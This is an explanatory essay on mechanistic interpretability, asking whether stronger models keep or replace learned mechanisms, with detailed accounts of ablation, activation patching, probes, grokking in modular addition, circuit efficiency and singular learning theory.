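# Do AI models replace their learned mechanisms as they become more capable, or extend them?

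## What it means for a stronger model to do the same task differently

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and most other current AI, produce their outputs. Researchers pick a task that a model can do, such as adding two numbers, and work out which internal parts do it and by what procedure. The work is slow, and each result describes one model at one stage of its training, so researchers want to know whether the stronger models that follow do the task in the same way. If stronger models keep and extend the mechanisms of weaker ones, researchers can build on earlier findings. If they use different mechanisms, researchers have to redo much of the work for each generation, and a safety check that relies on a known mechanism may stop working while the model's answers look as good as ever.

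Two systems can be equally accurate on a task while doing it differently. Suppose two programs add any pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up each answer in a table of all 10,000 sums. The other adds the units, carries a one where needed and adds the tens. Both score 100%, so their answers within that range can't reveal which program uses which method. An extreme version of the table is the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that passes for intelligent because it has memorized a reply to every input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) contrasts Blockhead with a compact internal rule that connects many facts at once.

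Testing 347 + 285 would distinguish the table from the column rule, because the table has no entry for that sum and the rule needs only one more column. But outputs can't distinguish two rules that are both fully general. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give the example of deciding whether a list of *n* numbers, each from 1 to *n*, contains every number in that range exactly once. One procedure sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, … *n*. Another only checks for duplicates, since *n* entries with no repeats must include all *n* possible values. Both are right on every such list. For this reason, Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, hold that serious research on what language models can do has to look at how they process information as well as at what they output.

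### Looking inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation that uses numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts them through repeated small corrections. A language model reads text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which run this calculation through a stack of *layers*. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from one token's position to another, and *MLP neurons* (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron), which transform the information at a single position. One run from input to next token is a *single pass*. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training.

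A *mechanism* is the internal process that causes a model's answers on a task. Describing it means naming its parts and the algorithm they carry out. A *circuit* is a small subset of the parts that accounts for most of the behavior. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how every head and every block of neurons in a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Researchers can therefore test claims about circuits by changing one contribution and letting the rest of the pass continue.

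*Ablation* switches off part of a network. The experimenter replaces that part's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the answers get worse. If they do, the network relied on the part for something, though perhaps for something as general as detecting that the text contains numbers. Some of the damage may also come from the replacement itself, which can put later layers into states that never occur in normal use.

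*Activation patching* is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on 23 + 45 and saves its internal states, then runs it on 23 + 41 and overwrites one state with the saved one. Without the overwrite, the second run gives 64. If the patched run gives 68, the copied state carried enough information about the first sum to produce that sum's answer. Parts of the model that only detect an addition problem do the same thing in both runs, so copying their states doesn't change the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the direction of copying matters. Copying a state from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the behavior. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was *necessary* to maintain it.

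Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores. Let *M* be any measure of performance on the task and *S* the set of parts under test:

$$\text{necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model with } S \text{ overwritten})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{M(\text{model with everything except } S \text{ overwritten})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

Suppose a model gets 90% of its sums right. If it gets 18% right when *S* is overwritten and 81% right when everything else is overwritten, then *S* scores 0.8 for necessity and 0.9 for sufficiency.

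The two scores can differ widely. Suppose a network holds both a table and a rule for small sums, and either is enough to produce the answer. If one is overwritten, the other still produces the answer, so each has a necessity near zero even though the network needs at least one of them. Copying a good state into a bad run would find both. When two parts have to cooperate, as the digit sum and the carry do, restoring one alone achieves nothing, while breaking either spoils the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda treat these two cases as OR and AND gates. The OR case makes necessity harder to measure, because transformers can contain backup heads, which contribute little to a task until an experimenter disables the head that normally does it. The backup usually makes up only part of the lost performance, so the disabled head still appears to matter, but less than it did.

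A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal states, without changing them, to predict some property, such as whether a sum involves a carry. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to measure how easily a linear boundary separates the classes at each layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because the network may encode the property in a way that no linear classifier can read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026)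 therefore distinguishes whether information is present, whether it is linearly decodable and how complex a decoder is needed to extract it. Researchers could train a more powerful probe, but it may pick up features that the network never uses, as Belinkov (2021) discusses in *Probing Classifiers*.

No single test is enough to show that a circuit produces a behavior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, requires four results together: patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler stand-in for the circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. Even then, the finding covers only inputs like those in the experiment, so a circuit that passes on two-digit sums is still only a hypothesis about five-digit sums.

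### Four outcomes

Suppose researchers have found the parts of a weaker model that cause its answers on a task, and a stronger model does the task better. One or more of four things may have happened to the old mechanism.

*Extension* means that the earlier mechanism still causes the answers, with parts added or sharpened. For example, a model might add numbers using many heuristic neurons, each of which fires for a simple numerical pattern and slightly favors the answers that fit it. It could improve just by gaining more of these neurons. Under extension, removing the old parts still breaks the behavior on both easy and hard cases, and removing only the additions returns the model to roughly its former level. Scoring easy and hard cases separately matters because if removing the old parts ruins two-digit sums but leaves five-digit sums intact, the model has kept one mechanism and acquired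 another, which an average over both kinds of sum would hide.

In *replacement*, a new mechanism produces the answers and the earlier one no longer contributes. Removing the old parts then has little effect, but this is weak evidence by itself because the old parts might still be a backup. A stricter test is to remove the new parts. If performance collapses immediately, and removing the old parts as well makes it no worse, the old mechanism is out of use. Probes are a poor guide because the old intermediate results may stay readable long after anything depends on them.

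*Reweighting* is a change in how much each of two mechanisms contributes to the answer, when both are present before and after. Beckmann and Queloz expect sophisticated mechanisms to coexist with crude ones in language models, so reweighting should be considered as seriously as the two cleaner outcomes. Detecting it requires measuring both contributions in both models, and the conclusion can depend on the measure used. Accuracy reflects only which answer scores highest. If the rule's contribution grows steadily while the table's shrinks, accuracy may stay flat for a long time and then jump, making a gradual change look like a sudden replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the *logit difference*, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a wrong one, because contributions roughly add up on that scale. Reweighting becomes replacement if it continues until one mechanism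 no longer contributes, so the label can depend on when the measurements are made.

The remaining possibility, *relocation*, applies to models that write intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Work that once happened inside a single pass now happens in the text, or the reverse. Evidence that the work happens in the text is that accuracy drops when the model can't write the steps, and that altering a step changes the final answer to match. If the answer stays the same after a step is altered, the model probably wasn't using the written steps to reach it. Relocation doesn't necessarily replace the old mechanism, because the model still writes each step using single passes. A model that adds 347 + 285 in columns still needs a pass to produce the 12 from 7 + 5, and it may use the same parts that used to do small sums directly.

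### Parts, algorithm and place

Whether a mechanism has changed also depends on the level of description. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to these models a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. In one of the paper's examples, all flying birds face the same aerodynamic problem, but different species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring.

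Two models that do the same task can differ in their *parts*, the heads and neurons involved, and in their *algorithm*, the steps and the representations those steps operate on. Language models can also differ in the *place* where they do the work, either within a single forward pass or across the text they write.

A model can change at one of these levels without changing at another. Training might shift a column rule from heads in layer 10 to heads in layer 14, which changes the parts but not the algorithm. It might instead retune neurons that held table entries until they compute carries, so that the same parts carry out a new algorithm. A model that starts to write out its columns has changed where it does the work, possibly without changing the steps. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, draw a finer distinction between what a network represents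 and the operations it performs on those representations. A model could change how it encodes a digit and still add column by column.

Ablation mainly tests whether a model uses particular parts. If the stronger model no longer uses the old parts, they have been replaced, but the new parts may or may not run the same algorithm. Whether the parts or the algorithm matter more depends on how the finding will be used. A monitor that reads particular neurons stops working once the computation moves to other neurons. A prediction about which sums the model will get wrong can still hold after such a move if the algorithm is unchanged.

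The algorithm is the hardest of the three to identify, because more than one algorithm may fit a given circuit and more than one circuit may implement a given algorithm. Sun and Toneva avoid part of this difficulty by defining two descriptions as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets researchers ask whether two models share an algorithm before they know what it is.

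### Routes to a stronger model

A *capability gain*, meaning higher accuracy or success on harder cases, can come from longer training, more data, more parameters or added training in reasoning. The meaning of "the old mechanism" depends on which of these produced the gain.

When a model becomes stronger through longer training, the researcher compares an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same network. Head 3 in layer 5 is the same head in both, so the researcher can remove exactly the parts the earlier checkpoint used. But Barez and colleagues point out that internal encodings drift during training, and a probe from one checkpoint works less well on another. They warn the field more generally: "Stability of a capability does not imply stability of its implementation."

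A larger model is usually a separate network that began from its own random weights. It never had the smaller model's parts, and so it cannot literally keep or discard them. "Extension" in this case means that the larger model has a counterpart of the smaller one's mechanism plus something more, and the researcher has to say what makes it a counterpart. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which parts of two models may correspond:

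- they do the same job;
- they sit at a similar depth;
- they appear at a similar point in training;
- they connect to other parts in similar ways;
- they occupy similar regions in the space of weights.

Trott treats doing the same job as the minimum requirement for calling two mechanisms the same, and other similarities as further grounds for confidence. An attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so it can't be used to match heads across separately trained models. The same problem arises when adding data involves a fresh training run. The added data may also include examples on which an old shortcut fails.

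Reasoning training starts from a finished language model and adjusts its weights, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach the right answer. As in longer training, the old components keep their places in the network. But the model also learns to write at length before it answers, so computation that used to happen inside the network may move into that text. Such relocation need not arise with the other ways of making a model stronger.

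Evidence about one route may therefore not apply to another, and the scale of the experiment can matter as much as the route. Much of what researchers know about longer training comes from studies of *grokking*, a delayed jump in test accuracy, mostly in small networks. Barez and colleagues caution that those experiments differ from language model training in the size of the data set, the number of passes over it and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Commercial developers also change several things at once. A new model may be larger than its predecessor and have had more data and more reasoning training, so researchers can't tell from comparing the two which of these changes altered a mechanism.

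To test whether a stronger model does a task differently, we need a weaker model and a set of parts that experiments have shown to cause its answers on that task. We also need to state how the stronger model was produced. We can then ask whether the same parts, or parts that do the same job, still cause the stronger model's answers, both on cases the weaker model could already solve and on cases it could not. Where they don't, we can ask whether whatever replaced them carries out the same algorithm, and whether it works within a single pass or through written steps.

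## Modular addition: from memorized answers to a general algorithm

Researchers have answered these questions most fully for a few very small networks that learned modular addition. Adding modulo *p* means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. On a clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. There are only *p* × *p* possible addition problems, so an experimenter can train a network on some of them, test it on all the rest and track every weight as it changes.

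### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to complete tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was represented by its own arbitrary symbol, so the networks could learn how numbers relate only from the equations. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), the discovery was an accident. Two of the researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, had watched their models memorize the sums in the training data and fail on new ones. They then left some runs going for days instead of the hours they had intended, and some of those models learned to add.

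The most dramatic run in the paper was on division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The researchers called this delayed improvement *grokking*. The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing another 1% of the data made the median wait 40–50% longer. With weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, networks needed less than half as much data to generalize as they did with most of the other changes the team tried. On a few operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the networks memorized the training data but never generalized, even with 95% of the table.

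Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned addition and found the numbers arranged in a loop. They did not work out what the network used the loop for.

### How the trained network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons learned for addition modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. They trained the network on 30% of these, about 3,800 pairs, and tested it on the rest. Each training step used the whole training set, so one step was also one *epoch*, or full pass through the data. With weight decay, the network had memorized its training pairs by about epoch 1,400. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

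The finished network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number *k*, which sets the frequency, it represents the input *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. A circle suits this task because adding *p* to a number turns the angle through *k* complete circles and so leaves it where it was. To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles, and two standard identities do that using only the cosines and sines it already has. Writing ω for 2π*k*/*p*:

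$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

$$\sin(\omega(a+b)) = \sin(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) + \cos(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

The attention heads and MLP neurons compute these products approximately. The network then has to turn the combined angle into a score for each possible answer *c*, and it does so by comparing the combined angle with the angle of *c*:

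$$\cos(\omega(a+b-c)) = \cos(\omega(a+b))\cos(\omega c) + \sin(\omega(a+b))\sin(\omega c)$$

The values of cos(ω*c*) and sin(ω*c*) are the same for every question, so the output weights can store them, and this last step is just a weighted sum. The result is largest, at 1, when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo *p*. The network does all this at several frequencies at once and adds the results. If each frequency has equal weight, the total is

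$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. The frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are enough, because 4, 5 and 6 give the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1, respectively.

| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
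| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer gets the same three cosines in some order, and they sum to −0.5. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle average to its center, so the cosines for *k* = 0 to 6 add up to zero. The *k* = 0 term is 1, so the other six sum to −1. The first three sum to half of that because the cosines for *k* and 7 − *k* are equal.

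With *p* = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbors. At *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbors score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a gap of only 0.0015. The network converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so it would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000 to make the right answer 99 times as likely as a neighbor. Weight decay penalizes weights that large. Any other single frequency has the same problem with different wrong answers. At *k* = 14, the answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at *k* = 35, so its two scores nearly cancel when added. An answer that is off by 16 still scores high at both frequencies, so the network needs a third to lower its total.

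The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores (113 possible answers to each of 12,769 questions). Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. To test whether the network depended on this structure, the researchers deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activity that the output weights used, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The loss, which measures how little probability the network gives to the right answer, rose from almost zero to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept those ten directions and deleted the rest, the loss fell to half its original value. In four more runs from different random starting weights, the networks used the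 same algorithm, but each had its own set of three or four frequencies.

### The new mechanism grew before accuracy rose

Once they knew which frequencies the final network used, Nanda and colleagues measured in two ways how much each earlier checkpoint relied on them. *Restricted loss* is the loss after keeping only these key frequencies in the network's scores, so it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. A memorized table should spread its information over all frequencies, so removing five of them should barely affect it, but the rotation algorithm can't work without the key frequencies. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network stops relying on memory for the pairs it has seen.

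The two measures divide the run into three phases.

- In *memorization*, up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together. Restricted loss stays high, so the key frequencies are contributing nothing yet.
- In *circuit formation*, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training loss and test loss are both flat. But excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, which means that the rotation algorithm is taking over the training pairs.
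- In *cleanup*, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrink sharply, restricted loss keeps falling and test loss suddenly drops.

So the general circuit forms while the memorizing one still works, and most of its growth happens before test accuracy changes. The delay makes sense because the scores from the two mechanisms add. On a training pair, both favor the right answer, so accuracy stays at 100%. On a new pair, the memorizing circuit has no stored answer and effectively adds noise. Suppose the general circuit puts the right answer 2 points ahead of a wrong one, but the noise puts the wrong one 3 points ahead. The network then answers incorrectly. If the first lead grows to 3 points and the second shrinks to 2, it answers correctly. Nanda and colleagues found direct support for this explanation. Partway through training, they could improve the network's accuracy just by deleting everything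 outside the key frequencies, so the network already contained an algorithm that was more accurate than its full output.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) found the same lag in another way, using 20 networks with one hidden layer trained on addition modulo 31. At each stage, the researchers fitted a new output layer to the hidden layer's activity, using only the training pairs and leaving the network unchanged. This new layer reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. Meanwhile, the training loss varied by less than 8%, and accuracy on the training pairs stayed perfect. The researchers used an unusual training rule that took steps of a fixed length however small the gradient, which helps the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. Their result shows that this kind of hidden change can happen, but not how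 common it is under ordinary training.

In the previous section's terms, the middle of Nanda and colleagues' training run is reweighting and the end is replacement. Deleting the new mechanism from the finished network makes it perform worse than guessing, while deleting everything else does no harm, so the memorized answers aren't even a backup. A correct description of how the network worked at epoch 1,400 would be wrong by the end of training.

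Weight decay drove the change in this setup. Under weight decay, a weight stays large only if training keeps rebuilding it, and the rotation circuit can fit the training data with smaller weights than the memorized table needs. Later work developed this idea into a theory of circuit efficiency. Without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' network never generalized, and excluded loss never rose. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty that pushes many individual weights to exactly zero could not. Weight decay isn't always required, though, because the famous division run in Power and colleagues' paper generalized without it. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports that outcomes varied across 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Some runs grokked, some memorized the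 training pairs but never generalized, some learned the pairs and then forgot them, and some never learned them.

### What the 2026 account of training added

Nanda and colleagues showed what the final algorithm was and when it appeared, but they could only speculate about how small corrections to random weights produce it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains much of that process for a simpler network, with one hidden layer of neurons and no attention.

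At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. Consider one frequency in one neuron. Its input weights for the number *j* contain a wave cos(ω*j* + φ), and its output weights for the answer *c* contain a wave cos(ω*c* + ψ). He and colleagues simplified the mathematics by having the neuron square its total input. The input is cos(ω*a* + φ) + cos(ω*b* + φ), and squaring it produces, among other terms, a wave in cos(ω(*a* + *b*) + 2φ). Multiplying by the output wave then gives a term proportional to cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*) + 2φ − ψ). This peaks at the right answer only if ψ = 2φ, so the mismatch *D* = 2φ − ψ determines whether the frequency is any use. If α is the strength of the input wave and β that of the output wave, then early in training

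$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

A well-aligned frequency has cos *D* near 1 and grows quickly. As it grows, it aligns faster, which speeds up its growth further. Each frequency follows these equations independently of the others, so small initial differences become large, and one frequency comes to dominate the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights decide which frequency wins. This would explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks all learned the same algorithm but used different frequencies.

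The same paper explains how unreliable neurons combine into a reliable network. Each neuron's output also contains unwanted waves that depend on its own φ. If the neurons at each frequency have evenly spread values of φ, most of these waves cancel. With every frequency present, the total score is proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[c = a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\,[c = 2a] + \frac{p}{4}\,[c = 2b]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo *p* and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer gets 2.5. Two wrong answers, 3 (twice 5) and 1 (twice 4), get 0.75, and the rest get −1. Some noise survives the cancellation, but it isn't enough to change the answer.

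He and colleagues' account of grokking, based on experiments with addition modulo 23, is the part of their work most relevant to the question of replacement. At the end of memorization, the network got every training pair right. It also got a new pair right if the training set contained the same two numbers in the other order, because the architecture treats *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* alike. It failed on all the remaining pairs. Yet many of its neurons already had a dominant frequency with weaker frequencies mixed in, which they call a "perturbed Fourier solution". Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the dominant ones kept growing, and test loss fell sharply. After about step 10,000, the training loss was so small that almost all further change came slowly from weight decay.

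Nanda and colleagues had described two separate solutions, with the general one forming alongside the memorized one. In He and colleagues' network, the general algorithm formed from the memorizing weights. I would still say the algorithm was replaced, since a network that fails on every truly new pair isn't running a general rule. But the network used the same neurons for both solutions, and many of them kept the frequency they already had.

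The two accounts may differ because of the amount of training data. He and colleagues trained on 75% of the table, compared with 30% in the earlier study, where the final frequencies played no part during memorization.

The proofs by He et al. cover only training from very small starting weights on the complete addition table, which leaves no unseen examples to generalize to, so their account of grokking rests on experiments. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that a theory which breaks the weights into frequencies from the outset assumes that frequencies are the right way to describe the task. The paper tries instead to derive the frequencies from the statistics of the training data.

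### How far the result reaches

In modular addition, a network can replace one mechanism with another during a single training run while its training accuracy stays perfect. But networks handle even closely related tasks differently. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, found that networks use all frequencies about equally for multiplication but only a few for addition. Number representations from a network that had learned addition helped a new network learn subtraction but hindered it on multiplication. The researchers found no clear pattern for polynomials that don't factor neatly. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that a team at MIT found grokking networks that don't always use rotation to add.

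A bigger obstacle to generalizing from this case is that the network memorized answers first only because it saw a small set of examples thousands of times. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs modulo 113, the network generalized immediately. They also trained a network on five-digit addition with new random sums at every step, and training and test loss fell together. When they limited the same task to 700 examples, grokking occurred again. With plentiful fresh data, the network didn't go through a long period of memorization, so it had no memorized solution to replace. Language models see most of their training text only about once, which is closer to the fresh-data case, although some facts and phrases recur often enough that a model could memorize them first.

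Delayed generalization also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, but they had to induce it, so their work doesn't show how often it arises in normal training. They also eliminated it on arithmetic.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose training was close to a single pass over its data. They compared ten checkpoints and found that the model did not grok all at once. The loss on different groups of training texts leveled off at different times, and performance on related test questions improved later, with longer delays for harder material. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. After the loss on a group of texts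 had leveled off, the routes those texts took through the experts kept becoming more alike. That would fit a shift from separate memorized answers to shared procedures, but it would also fit a model extending a shared procedure it already had. Routes show only which experts handled a text, and the same experts could run an old algorithm or a new one.

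## Why one learned solution displaces another: theory and tests

The modular addition network switched from stored answers to a rule even though the stored answers already gave it a perfect score on the training data. Whether language models do the same depends on what caused that switch. Circuit efficiency theory attributes it to the penalty on large weights, while singular learning theory attributes it to a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The quantization model does not include switching, and predicts that stronger models mostly add skills to the ones they have.

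### Circuit efficiency

Consider a network that already gets every training example right. Training still rewards confidence, so it pushes up the *logit*, or raw score, of each right answer, and that usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the weights back down. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the two pressures as one quantity that training minimizes:

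$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here α is the strength of weight decay and ‖θ‖ is the *parameter norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A circuit's *efficiency* is the size of the logit it produces per unit of parameter norm. If two circuits both get the training examples right, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

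Varma and colleagues argue that grokking follows from three conditions: the task has both a general and a memorizing solution, the general one is more efficient, and the network learns the general one more slowly. They checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorizing, where training could only adjust how much each contributed to the output. With all three conditions met, test loss fell after a delay. When they made the general table less efficient, test loss never fell. When they let the network learn both tables equally fast, test loss fell immediately.

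The general rule is more efficient than memorizing only if there is enough data. A rule that already handles a new example needs no extra weight for it, but a memorizing circuit has to store nearly every new example. Suppose the rule needs a weight norm of 10 to produce a certain logit, while memorizing needs 8 for 1,000 examples and 14 for 2,000. If the norm needed for memorizing grows linearly, the two are equal at about 1,330 examples. Memorizing needs a smaller norm than the rule below this *critical data set size* and a larger one above it.

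Varma and colleagues measured the parameter norm that memorization and the rotation algorithm each need to reach a given logit. They used addition modulo 113 and one-layer transformers like those of Nanda and colleagues. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorize. They trained others on large data sets and kept those whose logits came almost entirely from the rotation algorithm. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the data set grew, while the networks using the rotation algorithm needed the same norm at every data set size. Both norms varied a lot with the random starting weights.

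If the theory is right, a network that has learned the general rule should also be able to return to memorizing. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table and then continued training them on a small subset. Nothing in the subset contradicted the rule, and the networks still got every training pair right. But on small enough subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, which the researchers call *ungrokking*. With roughly 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks settled at about 70%. The strength of weight decay had almost no effect on the subset size at which accuracy dropped. The theory predicts this, because stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor and so doesn't change which circuit has the smaller penalty. The team repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, and in many cases test accuracy again fell, often to nearly zero.

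Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might keep both and get only some of the unseen pairs right, which is called *semi-grokking*. Varma and colleagues looked for it in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs. At least 6 runs ended that way, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Other runs only paused at partial accuracy, such as one that rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then reached 100%. Semi-grokking is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking, because under the theory it could happen but was not certain to.

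The critical size is also less fixed than this account suggests. Networks starting from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% test accuracy, more than twice as many as ungrokking networks needed to keep it. Varma and colleagues accept that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. They also accept that their explanation depends on weight decay, although some networks grok without it. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar bias.

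The theory leaves open whether the losing circuit disappears. In the simulation, this depended on how fast the weight penalty grows as a circuit gets stronger. If doubling a circuit's output more than doubles its penalty, splitting the output between circuits lowers the total penalty, and the less efficient circuit keeps a small share. Otherwise, one circuit takes over completely. The real networks seemed to split the output. As the data set grew, the ratio of the rule's logit to the memorized one rose smoothly across six orders of magnitude, although the researchers warn that their measure tends to understate memorization. The apparent replacement may therefore be an extreme case of reweighting.

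### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't follow one network through training. It gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates those probabilities as examples arrive. After *n* examples, the probability of the region around a solution depends on its *free energy*, and the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable:

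$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

*L* is the solution's average loss per example, and λ is its *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity. The first term arises because each example multiplies a solution's probability by about *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>. The second reflects how precisely the weights have to be set. With *n* examples, weight settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/*n* are effectively indistinguishable. The volume of settings within that margin of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as (1/*n*)<sup>λ</sup>, and the negative logarithm of this is λ log *n*. A solution has a lower λ if it still works when its weights change slightly.

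The loss term grows in proportion to *n* and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so accuracy eventually outweighs simplicity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 20, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.08 and a complexity of 60. Their free energies are:

| Examples *n* | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 238 | 494 |
| 19,800 | 2,178 | 2,178 |
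| 100,000 | 10,230 | 8,691 |

The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 19,000 examples, the simple solution is about 1.3 million times as probable as the complex one, but by 20,500 the complex one is about 390,000 times as probable as the simple one.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for a switch of this kind in transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each prompt gave examples of a hidden formula, a weighted sum of eight numbers plus noise, and the model had to predict the next result. The researchers drew each formula from a fixed list of *M* formulas. A model could estimate the weights from the prompt alone, which works for any formula, or it could store the list and average its entries according to how well each fitted the prompt. Storing the list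 is more accurate in training, where the right formula is always on it, but a longer list requires a more complex solution.

With lists of 16 to 128 formulas, the models first approached the general method and then switched to the stored list, so their error on new formulas fell and then rose again. With 362 or more formulas, they approached the general method and kept using it. Carroll and colleagues estimated each trained model's complexity by randomly nudging its weights and measuring how much the loss rose. As the theory requires, the stored list's complexity grew with the number of formulas, and it overtook the general method's at around the list length where models began to approach the general method before switching. But the estimate stopped rising above 32 formulas, which surprised the researchers. The theory also implies that models should always end up using the stored list, and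 the researchers could not establish why those with long lists never switched.

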